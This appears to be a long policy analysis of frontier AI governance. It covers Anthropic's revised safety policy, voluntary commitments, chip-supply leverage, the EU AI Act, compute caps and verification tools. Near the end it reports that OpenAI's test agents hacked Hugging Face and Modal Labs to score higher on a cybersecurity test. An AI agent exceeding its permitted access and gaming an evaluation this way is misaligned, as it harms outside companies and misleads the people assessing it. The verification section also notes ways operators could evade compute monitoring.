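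Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The old policy contained an exception, at first only for an extreme emergency and later for any case where a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Keeping the promise to pause would also have given Anthropic a reason to decide that its models had not quite reached a threshold. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep.

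Anthropic's argument about competition implies that it did not trust other developers to keep the commitments they made in Seoul. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all made the same promise as Anthropic not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not control. If Anthropic had trusted them to keep it, it would not have expected to fall behind less careful developers by pausing. The weak wording of the other companies' frameworks suggests that Anthropic was right not to trust them.

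It is debatable whether Anthropic broke its Seoul promise. The signatories agreed that their "approaches" might change if they publicly explained why, and Anthropic did so at length. But the promise to hold back a dangerous model is hard to describe as just an approach. No body has the authority to settle the question, and Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to change its policy.

The new policy still includes two conditional promises to delay development. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. If Anthropic has a clear lead in such models, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are worse. The second promise depends on good evidence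 about what other companies are doing, which an international body could in principle supply.

### A delay that no government asked for

On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping the promise to pause, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research is continuing.

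The delay came during a wider American debate about slowing AI development, in which Amodei had taken a leading part. No international body, including the UN and the G7, had asked for the delay.

It also does not seem to be the old policy under another name. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, a judgment based mainly on what it expected from future models. At that threshold, version 3.0 of the policy calls for ambitious security projects, complete logs of critical AI development and Risk Reports with outside review, but not for a pause.

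Anthropic's delay of a frontier training run may have little effect on the pace of AI. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Still, none of the international pledges is known to have changed a frontier training run. Anthropic delayed the run when it no longer had a written promise to pause. It had delayed no runs under that promise, which was in place for more than two years.

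### What companies would have done anyway

Publishing a framework was the easiest Seoul promise to check, and at most about eight of the twenty signatories did so because of the commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit. Magic published one in July 2024 but was not yet a signatory that September. Eight companies published around the deadline, and the other eight have not published a proper framework.

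The true number could be lower. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and any developer that wanted to keep selling its most capable models in Europe would soon have to explain how it managed severe risks. Some of the eight companies might have written a framework for that reason alone. But the Act does not explain why so many wrote one within the same few months, well before they had to.

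Testing is harder to assess because companies have their own reasons to do it. A developer whose model helped someone make a biological weapon would face lawsuits and probably harsh new laws. But Anthropic says that its own policy, a commitment it wrote for itself before the Seoul summit, pushed it to build better filters against such help, which it put in place in May 2025. This is the company's own account, but it is specific and fits the timing.

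Four leading developers agreed at Bletchley in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Access has since widened in the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic made testing agreements with a government agency in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. These agreements are also voluntary, but they are with a government that can restrict the companies' exports and buys their products.

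The voluntary commitments generally had the most effect where companies had the least to lose by complying. Writing a framework takes a few employees a few months and improves a company's reputation with regulators and recruits. Outside testing costs more and may turn up something embarrassing. Delaying a training run leaves expensive chips idle or doing less valuable work while competitors catch up.

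The Dialogue could influence developers through one clause of the Seoul text, in which the companies agreed that their risk thresholds should "align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". If the United States joined a common understanding in New York that described an intolerable risk, such as an AI system that copies itself to other computers without permission, campaigners could ask OpenAI or Google why their thresholds did not match it. The companies could answer that a common understanding is not an agreement in the sense they meant. If the United States did not join, American developers would have made no commitment to align with the understanding.

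## What can states with little compute withhold or offer?

The chips in American data centres depend on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories, South Korean memory and Japanese materials. The governments of these places could, in theory, stop the supply, and any government can set conditions for American developers who want to sell in its market. In the worked example of the American choice between agreements, the United States preferred a universal deal only once other countries added something of value. Chipmaking supplies and market access are the main things they can add.

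Threatening to withhold most of the supplies they control would give these states little leverage, because they need American technology, customers and protection at least as much as the United States needs their products. They can more easily use access to their customers as leverage, but rules about what companies may sell have only a limited effect on how those companies train their models.

### Why ASML gives the Dutch little leverage

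ASML, a Dutch company, makes every extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in the world. Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and the most advanced chips need light with a very short wavelength. ASML's machines produce it by firing a laser at droplets of tin, which reach about 220,000 degrees Celsius. The company builds around 70 of these machines a year. Three American start-ups hope to make the light with particle accelerators instead, but outside experts think commercial use could take many years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Semiconductor supplier ASML continues to dominate, but for how long?*

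ASML therefore holds a very strong chokepoint, a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that they can deny it to others. Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) use it as an example of how a country's place in the supply chain can give it far more leverage than its diplomatic weight suggests.

The best evidence on whether it does comes from *Challenges to Chokepoints*, for which Dylan interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials who had negotiated over sales of ASML's older "DUV immersion" machines to China. In January 2023 the Dutch government agreed to limit these sales, and its controls followed that June. But the government then licensed ASML to keep shipping until January 2024, and China's share of the company's DUV immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023.

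In October 2023 the United States extended its export rules to some of the less advanced machines that ASML builds in the Netherlands. In January 2024 the Dutch revoked licences for the more advanced machines. In September 2024 the Dutch adopted matching controls so that the American rules would no longer apply.

This history contains some evidence of Dutch leverage. The United States restricted its own equipment makers first, in October 2022, which a senior official called a "down payment". The Dutch also got several months of very profitable sales. But the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, so the delay did not show that the Dutch had successfully resisted. The United States could also have used a stronger rule from the start, one that covers foreign goods made with American technology. A former official called it a "pistol on the table". The Biden administration held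 back mainly because it valued its alliances, and none of the former American officials cited fear of Dutch retaliation.

The United States has little to fear from the Dutch government withholding ASML's EUV machines, because ASML depends on the United States to make them. Its subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source, and ASML builds the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Stopping deliveries would hurt American chip companies badly, but the United States could then stop ASML from building the machines at all.

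This is only one negotiation, and former officials may play down how much they worried. The United States also made the request in that case, whereas the Dutch would be the ones asking for limits on American AI. Still, it is hard to see why the Dutch would do better when asking for more.

Dylan concludes that a middle power, a state other than the United States and China with real economic, regulatory or technical weight, needs to meet three conditions to have leverage:

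1. It controls something that the leading power cannot easily replace.
2. Losing that thing would cost the leading power more than it costs the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand retaliation for long enough.

The Netherlands meets only the first.

### Factories, memory and materials

Taiwan's TSMC, which makes chips that other companies design, had 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). TSMC's share rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, Focus Taiwan reported. These figures cover all kinds of chips, including those for phones, and probably understate TSMC's share of the most advanced ones.

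TSMC already makes some advanced chips in Arizona, but the United States would need years to replace the factories in Taiwan. Taiwan is still in a weaker position than the Netherlands to make threats, because it relies on American weapons and support against China. A general halt in Taiwanese production would also be a clumsy way to press the United States, since Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in chip supply.

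South Korea dominates high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor and supplies it with data. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The United States therefore has a supplier of its own, but Micron would have to make more than five times as much as it does now to replace the Korean supply.

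A worldwide shortage has made memory more valuable. The market for DRAM, the broader category of computer memory, was almost five times as large as a year earlier. This strengthens South Korea's position, but it also means the country would lose more revenue by refusing to sell, and South Korea relies on American troops for its defence.

Japan leads in ultra-pure materials and some critical machinery for chipmaking, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. The United States could find substitutes for some of these materials faster than for others. Japan has the same difficulty as South Korea, because the United States is both its main customer for advanced technology and its military protector.

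China's rare earths are the exception, because China has used them against the United States with some success. China refines most of the world's supply. In 2025 it began requiring licences to export several of the metals, which left manufacturers abroad short of magnets. The United States eased some of its own export controls in the deals that followed. China comes close to meeting all three of Dylan's conditions. It earns little from the metals compared with the damage a shortage can do, and it does not depend on American protection.

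But China used this leverage to get relief from tariffs and technology controls. It could use the same leverage to demand limits on frontier training, though those limits would presumably apply to Chinese companies too.

### Power and places to build

Electricity and land are more valuable now that grid capacity and local opposition are slowing construction in the United States. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, lists very large AI data centres that companies and governments have announced in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. They add up to almost 24 gigawatts, compared with about 30 gigawatts of AI data centres worldwide at the start of 2026. Many of the announced sites may never open.

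A country that wants to host a data centre has little bargaining power before construction, because an investor who dislikes its terms can build in another country. It has more afterwards, when the owner cannot move the building and the host controls the electricity supply. But a government that used this stronger bargaining position to demand new terms would probably not attract another large data centre.

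| Asset | Main holders | Current position | How fast could the United States replace it? | Cost to the holder of withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Netherlands | 100% of supply | Many years | Could destroy ASML's business |
| Contract chipmaking | Taiwan | TSMC has 72.5% of revenue | Several years | Lost income, and possibly American protection |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | About 83% of the market | Several years, with help from Micron | Lost sales during a boom, and strain on the alliance |
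| Chipmaking materials | Japan | Leading supplier | Depends on the material | Lost exports, and strain on the alliance |
| Rare earths | China | Most of the world's refining | Several years | Fairly low |
| Power and sites | Gulf states, India, Canada and others | Almost 24 gigawatts announced | Quickly, since hosts compete | Lost investment |
| Customers | The EU and most other states | Widely spread | Hard to replace a large market | Worse access to American models |

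The replacement times are rough judgements, and a crisis could shorten them if the US government spent enough money.

### Access to the European market

The EU can make demands of American developers without stopping any exports. Its AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. General-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks.

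The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, although the developer can contest this. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $40 billion could be fined $1.2 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

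The Act gives few details on how to carry out these duties. Those are in the Code of Practice, which, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out, binds only the companies that sign it. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both still have to obey the Act, but they can try to show in other ways that they comply.

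In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which mainly delayed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, or on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

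That delay doesn't cover the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. The Omnibus did weaken the system around those duties by removing the European Commission's power to make a code of practice apply generally, which the Commission could have used to extend the Code to companies that refuse to sign. It also strengthened the AI Office slightly, because some providers now report incidents directly to it instead of to national authorities.

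The delay may still influence how American developers see the rest of the Act. When the EU postpones one set of rules a week before they start, companies have some reason to expect it to compromise on others. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, thinks enforcing the Act against frontier developers is politically fragile. If an American company paid a large fine under the Act, that would be good evidence against his view.

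### What other countries have written into law

Few other countries have comparable rules. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer but have some influence over how people use AI, among them the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and South Africa. They looked for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

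They found 382 provisions in laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills, as of 30 July 2026. Only 85 were in binding law. The EU had 26, Brazil 18, Britain 12 and South Korea 8, and seven other jurisdictions had the remaining 21 between them. Ten of the twenty had no binding provisions of their own, including France and Germany, where the EU's rules apply directly.

The totals overstate how strictly Brazil and Britain regulate developers. Brazil's 18 provisions come from criminal, court and election rules, while its general AI bill has been before the legislature for more than three years. All 12 of Britain's provisions come from laws on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on the company that builds a general-purpose model. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study legally requires developers to test their models, and none has a binding rule in force that requires them to report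 serious AI incidents.

South Korea is the only other one with a general AI law that places binding duties on model developers. But its threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> training calculations, ten times the EU's, and a model must also meet conditions on how advanced it is and how severe its risks are. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations would face the EU's strictest duties but not South Korea's.

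Most of the bans are also poorly suited to controlling frontier models. Of the 127 bans, 90 concern how people use AI, 24 concern what it can do and 13 concern harmful results. A regulator can test for a dangerous ability before release, but can usually enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it. More than half of the bans don't specify who would detect a breach.

Schwab and colleagues based their categories partly on the EU's own law, which makes the EU's coverage look more complete. Counting provisions also reveals little about how strict a government is. Japan, for example, has no binding rules in the study, but companies there often treat official guidance as an order.

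### Do rules on sale affect training?

A rule about selling models can change how developers train them if changing the training is the easiest way to comply. Suppose the AI Office finds that a model gives too much help with biological weapons. The developer could remove the relevant material from the training data of its next model. It would probably sell that model everywhere, so customers in Texas would get the safer version too.

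A company could also leave the model unchanged and add a filter for European users, or release the model later in Europe. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement among researchers about whether companies are likely to keep a separate standard for Europe. Christoph argues that AI companies can easily do so, because the trained model, the expensive part, stays the same while the documents vary by market. Data protection was different, because companies had to rebuild their systems to comply with European law and then had little reason to maintain a weaker version elsewhere. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and that adapting a model for each market would cost too much.

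Both could be right about different duties. A report to the AI Office affects only Europe, and a company can write it after training. But better protection against theft covers the same model weights no matter who the customers are. The case for a worldwide effect is therefore strongest for EU requirements that a developer cannot meet for one market alone.

The Act has some influence before a sale. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, and it can learn this before training ends. Companies that sign the Code also agree to assess risks during development.

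The EU has much less influence over models that companies keep to themselves. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. An American developer could train a very capable model and use it for a year to speed up its own AI research. If the developer sold only weaker models in Europe, the AI Office would have little basis for intervening. California's law does cover internal use, but California has an advantage because several of these developers are based there.

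Market access is therefore useful for getting tests, security measures and incident reports for models on sale. It is a weak tool for limiting the size of a training run, and weaker still if companies don't sell their most important models.

### Shared compute and guaranteed access

Several proposals would have middle powers pool their resources. *Programmable Sovereignty* calls for "coordinated specialisation", in which each country contributes what it does well to a shared set of AI capabilities. The Tony Blair Institute advises governments to build leverage in a few specific areas and otherwise stay open to trade.

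Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) has the most detailed plan, a coalition built around Europe, Japan and South Korea. Members would share large training runs, computing infrastructure and testing, while each country kept control of its own applications. Governments would also promise to buy from one another's companies, which would give those companies enough customers to grow. The plan focuses on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and railways, where buyers may care more about security and legal control than about price.

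It would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. By comparison, the EU opened a tender in July 2026 that offers up to €10 billion of public money for up to seven large AI centres, and it hopes to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. That is far less than the largest American technology companies are spending.

Money would not remove the dependence on American hardware either. Noetra, a Japanese project that 44 companies and organisations have invested in, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. The US government could restrict the supply of replacements. Brookings suggests that the coalition stockpile chips and be able to move its work between suppliers, which would help it survive a short dispute.

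Europe 2031 makes the more ambitious proposal that Europe triple its share of the world's AI compute, from about 5% to 15%, by 2031. It argues that foreign governments would then be more reluctant to cut off Europe's access to models. It also suggests that Europe use its place in the supply chain to obtain more American chips. The Dutch experience makes such a bargain doubtful, although Europe as a whole could withstand more pressure than the Netherlands alone.

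Poorer countries need cheaper forms of sharing. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) cites Brazil's AI plan, which supports 100 joint research projects with partners in Latin America and Africa. Such projects can produce useful models in local languages, but they do not give anyone influence over frontier training.

States with little compute can also bargain for access to American models. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI" strategies, which are plans for a country to develop and use AI in line with its own interests. Chatham House, a London think tank, has advised governments to offer frontier companies specialised capabilities in return for guaranteed long-term access to models or compute. Leicht similarly wants middle powers to strengthen their negotiating position and plan how to import frontier AI.

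A company can honor a guarantee to foreign customers only as far as its government allows. In June 2026, the US government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and a contract with Anthropic would not have protected a foreign customer from the directive. Mayer Brown's legal analysis *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department treated remote use of the models as an export, although it had said in three opinions since 2009 that remote use of cloud software was not one. One customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

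American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back first, so a foreign hospital or power company would want the US government to promise that it would also be among the first to regain access in the next emergency. Allies with valuable supplies might negotiate such a promise, but it would not make the models safer.

### Chinese models as a second supplier

Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026. Brookings notes that open-weight models cost very little to obtain, which weakens the commercial case for middle powers to build their own.

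Customers have some bargaining power because the US government wants other countries to buy American AI. Companies had submitted 78 applications to its export programme by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). A buyer with a good Chinese alternative can ask for better terms. The June cut-off gave buyers another reason to look for an alternative, and Brookings warned that the cut-off had damaged trust in American AI.

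The option of switching to open-weight models from China helps states with little compute bargain for access to American models more than for restraint by American companies. If the EU demanded costly safety measures and American companies withdrew, some European users would switch to the Chinese models. The AI Act applies to Chinese developers too, but the AI Office cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. The US government could then argue that strict rules had cost American companies business without making anyone safer.

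Downloading a model also does not guarantee the next one, because a Chinese company can stop publishing its models.

### Asking for access while threatening to withhold

Governments that ask the United States for chips and models are in a poor position to threaten it. Brookings expects the United States to react even to a cautious coalition of middle powers. The US government could attach conditions to licences for advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, impose tariffs on semiconductors or use its security relationships to discourage countries from joining. Brookings therefore advises the coalition not to use its position in the supply chain to apply pressure.

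A draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026 and described by Brookings, shows what such a reaction might look like. The draft tells the countries that signed the American statement on AI opportunities in June that they cannot combine Pax Silica, the US supply-chain group, with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It seems to be aimed at China's new AI organisation, but the wording is broad enough to cover a coalition of American allies. Reuters could not confirm whether the department would send it.

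Dependence on American cloud companies makes resistance harder. Richardson and colleagues reviewed data centre projects outside the United States and could identify a domestic operator for only 11% of the investment value. A government that restricted exports to the United States might itself rely on American companies to keep its ministries' and hospitals' systems running.

Many governments therefore cooperate where they can and prepare for trouble. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that these governments had decided to join Pax Silica, work with American companies where possible and "build around what we can't". This approach is sensible for each government but gives the United States little reason to change its policy.

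The EU has been cautious in the UN as well. In its Geneva statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the EU offered to share its experience of regulating AI, but did not suggest that access to its market or to European chipmaking machines might depend on what others agreed to.

Offers are more likely to work than threats because they would give the United States something it needs, and an ally would not have to damage its own industry to make an offer credible. Allies could promise priority supplies of memory chips during a shortage, or quick permits and reliable power for data centres whose operators accept outside inspection. But companies in these countries already sell most of these things to the United States at a profit, so their governments would have to offer something beyond ordinary trade.

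### What the Global Dialogue could join together

The countries with chokepoints do not need the Dialogue to coordinate. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea could discuss chip exports in a small meeting, where it would be easier to agree and to keep a plan secret. Taiwan, the most important chokepoint holder, could not take part as a member state because it is not in the UN, and China opposes giving it a seat. China would take part in the Dialogue, but it wants fewer restrictions on the chip trade and is unlikely to help American allies plan new ones.

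The Dialogue is more useful for coordinating access to customers, because nearly every country has some. Small markets could have more influence together, as an invented example shows. Suppose a safety rule would cost a developer $500 million a year, mostly for work on the model itself. A country where the developer earns $50 million a year in profit cannot get it to comply, because leaving would be cheaper. If twenty such countries adopt the same rule, leaving them all would cost the developer $1 billion a year, so it would comply. If they write twenty different rules, each requiring $500 million a year of separate work, the developer would still leave.

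The same arithmetic limits what customers can achieve. If a restriction on training cost the developer $20 billion a year, more than 400 such countries would have to insist on it, over twice the UN's membership of 193. The EU would count for as much as many small countries, but even with the EU, a coalition of customers could probably secure tests and reports long before a smaller training run.

The twenty countries would also all have to keep the rule. The developer could offer one of them early access or a new data centre in exchange for dropping it, and many governments went to Geneva hoping for those things. A non-binding text cannot stop a government from accepting.

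A more modest way to join markets is to make their rules compatible. According to Chatham House, Costa Rica suggested in Geneva that countries aim for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, with shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents, incident reports that other countries can use, and tests that work in several languages. The EU and South Korea could begin by explaining how developers can use evidence that they comply with one of their laws to show that they comply with the other. South Korea's UN ambassador, who co-chairs the New York session, could put this on the agenda.

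Such an agreement would spare companies duplicate tests and give governments without their own testing institutes better information about the models they buy. It would work even if the United States did not join, as long as US companies wanted to sell to the countries that did.

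## What would have to be added for the dialogue to constrain frontier development?

A binding limit on frontier training would need a defined threshold, a way to check compliance, the consent of the United States, a matching commitment from China, and a penalty for breaking it. The Global Dialogue could help participants define the threshold and agree on some ways to check compliance, but it can do little or nothing about the rest.

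### A size limit and a waiting period

A government could cap the number of calculations a company may use to train one model. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide cap, which they call a "Compute Pause Button". They prefer to limit compute because officials can count it before a dangerous model exists, whereas safety tests miss dangers that nobody thought to test for.

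Inspectors would have roughly 96 days before a training run reached 10<sup>27</sup> calculations at a site with 300,000 H100 chips, about the size of SpaceX's Colossus 1. The run would pass 10<sup>26</sup> in under ten days. This estimate assumes that each chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second at the precision often used for training, and that developers get 40% of that in practice.

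Officials would have to keep changing the cap. The compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months, so at that rate the largest runs would reach a cap set at twice today's maximum in about six months. Developers also learn to get the same performance from less compute, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the cap when that happens. If a new model matched an older one with a quarter of the compute, experts could cut the cap to a quarter of its previous level.

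A waiting period would limit how soon a company can use a new model to build the next one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

The wait would delay progress by less than its full length, because researchers would keep using the previous model. If a new model makes research 20% faster, researchers using the old model would do in a 60-day wait what would take 50 days with the new one, so the company would lose ten days. The delay grows if each model speeds up research more than the last.

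Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that superintelligence would arrive about four months later. They use a model from Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, so the similar results are not independent evidence.

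| What a limit needs | What exists now | What the Global Dialogue could do |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold | EU and South Korean thresholds that trigger duties but do not cap training | Help, by agreeing how to count compute |
| Verification | Developers' own figures, and outside evaluators at some companies | Help a little, with common methods but no inspectors |
| American consent | No federal limit on training | Nothing directly |
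| A Chinese commitment | An alert channel with the United States, but no limits | Little, beyond giving China a place to announce one |
| A penalty | Fines in the EU and California for breaking other rules | Nothing |

The United States could consent through a treaty, which needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, or through an ordinary law. A common understanding reached in New York would need neither, so it would not bind American companies. The UN Security Council can impose penalties, but the United States could veto them.

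### How to check compliance

Inspectors enforcing a cap would need to know where the chips are, whether they are training a model, and how many calculations they have done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 tools for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on compute, and rates each as usable now, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), needing research and development, or speculative.

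| Tool | Maturity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Usable now | They leave out developers that own their chips |
| Monitoring of electricity use | Usable now for finding large sites | Climate simulations can look like AI training |
| Data-centre inspections | Usable now | They take many people and cannot be continuous |
| Software that recognises AI training | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Nobody has tested it properly against cheating |
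| Chip register | Near-term | Chips are hard to detect at borders |
| Chip location checks | Near-term | An operator might fake the signals |
| Proof of how a developer trained a model | Needs research | No secure method works at frontier scale |
| Meters inside chips | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Remote off-switches | Needs research | Many states would reject foreign control of their chips |
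| Runs that need several governments' approval | Speculative | Nobody has built one |

A chip register would give every advanced chip an identity number and record each owner. This is feasible because so few factories make the chips. A trusted server could then check whether a registered chip had moved by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

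Finding out what the chips have done is much harder. To prove how it trained a model, a developer could save copies of the model at regular intervals and record the data used between them. An inspector would choose one interval, repeat the training and see whether the result matched. A meter inside each chip would be simpler for the inspector. It would count calculations and stop the chip when its licence ran out. H100s already have counters, but these are meant for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them.

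Ansari estimates that the most important treaty tools are at least six to eight years away, including up to four years to develop the meters and another four to get them into enough chips. The estimate for getting them into chips may be too cautious. If new AI computing capacity keeps doubling every nine months, chips sold in the next 18 months will make up about three-quarters of all the compute sold by then. But the remaining quarter would equal all the AI compute in the world today, which is more than enough for a frontier training run.

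Ansari's ratings are one researcher's judgement, based on published research without a survey of experts, and they may miss better tools that companies or governments keep secret. The review is still useful for deciding what to build first. Inspectors, registers and location checks could come years before meters and would make it hard to hide a large site, though a developer could still lie about what happens inside it.

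A developer could also split a training run across many sites. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, small by frontier standards, using computers on different continents connected by ordinary internet links. If that method works for frontier models, inspecting the largest data centers will no longer be enough.

None of the chip tools would do much to enforce a waiting period. Only someone inside Anthropic could tell whether its researchers are using a new model or an old one to design the next, because a chip register doesn't record that. Amodei therefore wants frontier developers to give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, as banks do for resident supervisors. Anthropic has begun doing this voluntarily. It is much harder to imagine Chinese inspectors getting such access at OpenAI, or American inspectors at DeepSeek.

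### Starting with the United States and China

Lifland argues for an agreement with China because the AI Futures Project thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

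Ansari also puts agreements between two states before a universal treaty, and says nuclear governance developed in that order. But the first US-Soviet agreements to limit their own missiles came in 1972, four years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

An agreement between the United States and China would cover about 82% of the world's AI compute without having to satisfy 193 governments. Its main weakness is verification, because each government would risk its position by relying on tools that may not be ready until the 2030s. Amodei has said he would accept a verifiable pause if it were "truly global" and included China, but he thinks this is unlikely, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

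The Dialogue would have a role at the end of this sequence, when the two governments could bring their agreement to the UN for others to join, as the nuclear powers did in 1968. The other members would be accepting terms they had not written and would probably demand access to AI in return.

### A coalition that controls access to chips

Another sequence begins with a group of countries that trade chips freely with one another but set conditions on trade with everyone else. Ansari describes Haydn Belfield's plan for a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. In June 2026 Amodei suggested a coalition of democracies that would coordinate chip access and safety standards.

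The coalition could sell advanced chips only to countries that register them and admit inspectors. India, for example, would have a strong reason to accept, and the coalition could punish a breach by refusing the next shipment. Of the three sequences, only this one includes a penalty from the start.

The penalty would not work on the United States, which has the most compute. A coalition led by the United States could make India accept inspectors, but the other members depend too heavily on the United States to make it do the same. A coalition is therefore a plausible way to spread a limit only after the United States has accepted it. Very strict conditions could also speed up chipmaking in the countries left out.

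### American law first

The United States has jurisdiction over most frontier developers, so a single US law could limit them without waiting for China or the UN. Ansari's ratings also support starting with national regulation, because a national regulator can use existing tools such as cloud records and inspections.

Support for limits grew after 21 July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its test agents had hacked the companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). No international pledge is known to have forced a company to pause training.

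A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that now has 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI lab. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown, as Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Their reason was that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

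In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress now. He proposed evaluators inside companies, common standards and limits among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the call within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented. That month, a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the companies to negotiate a pacing framework themselves, with independent verification, while governments worked on rules.

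In his November essay, Amodei turned the plan into principles for a federal law. Besides the waiting period and the evaluators, he wants mandatory risk assessments, testing by the government or licensed outsiders, and limits on models whose abilities outpace their safeguards. The law would let the government block both a model's release and its training, and this last power is the one the US government now lacks.

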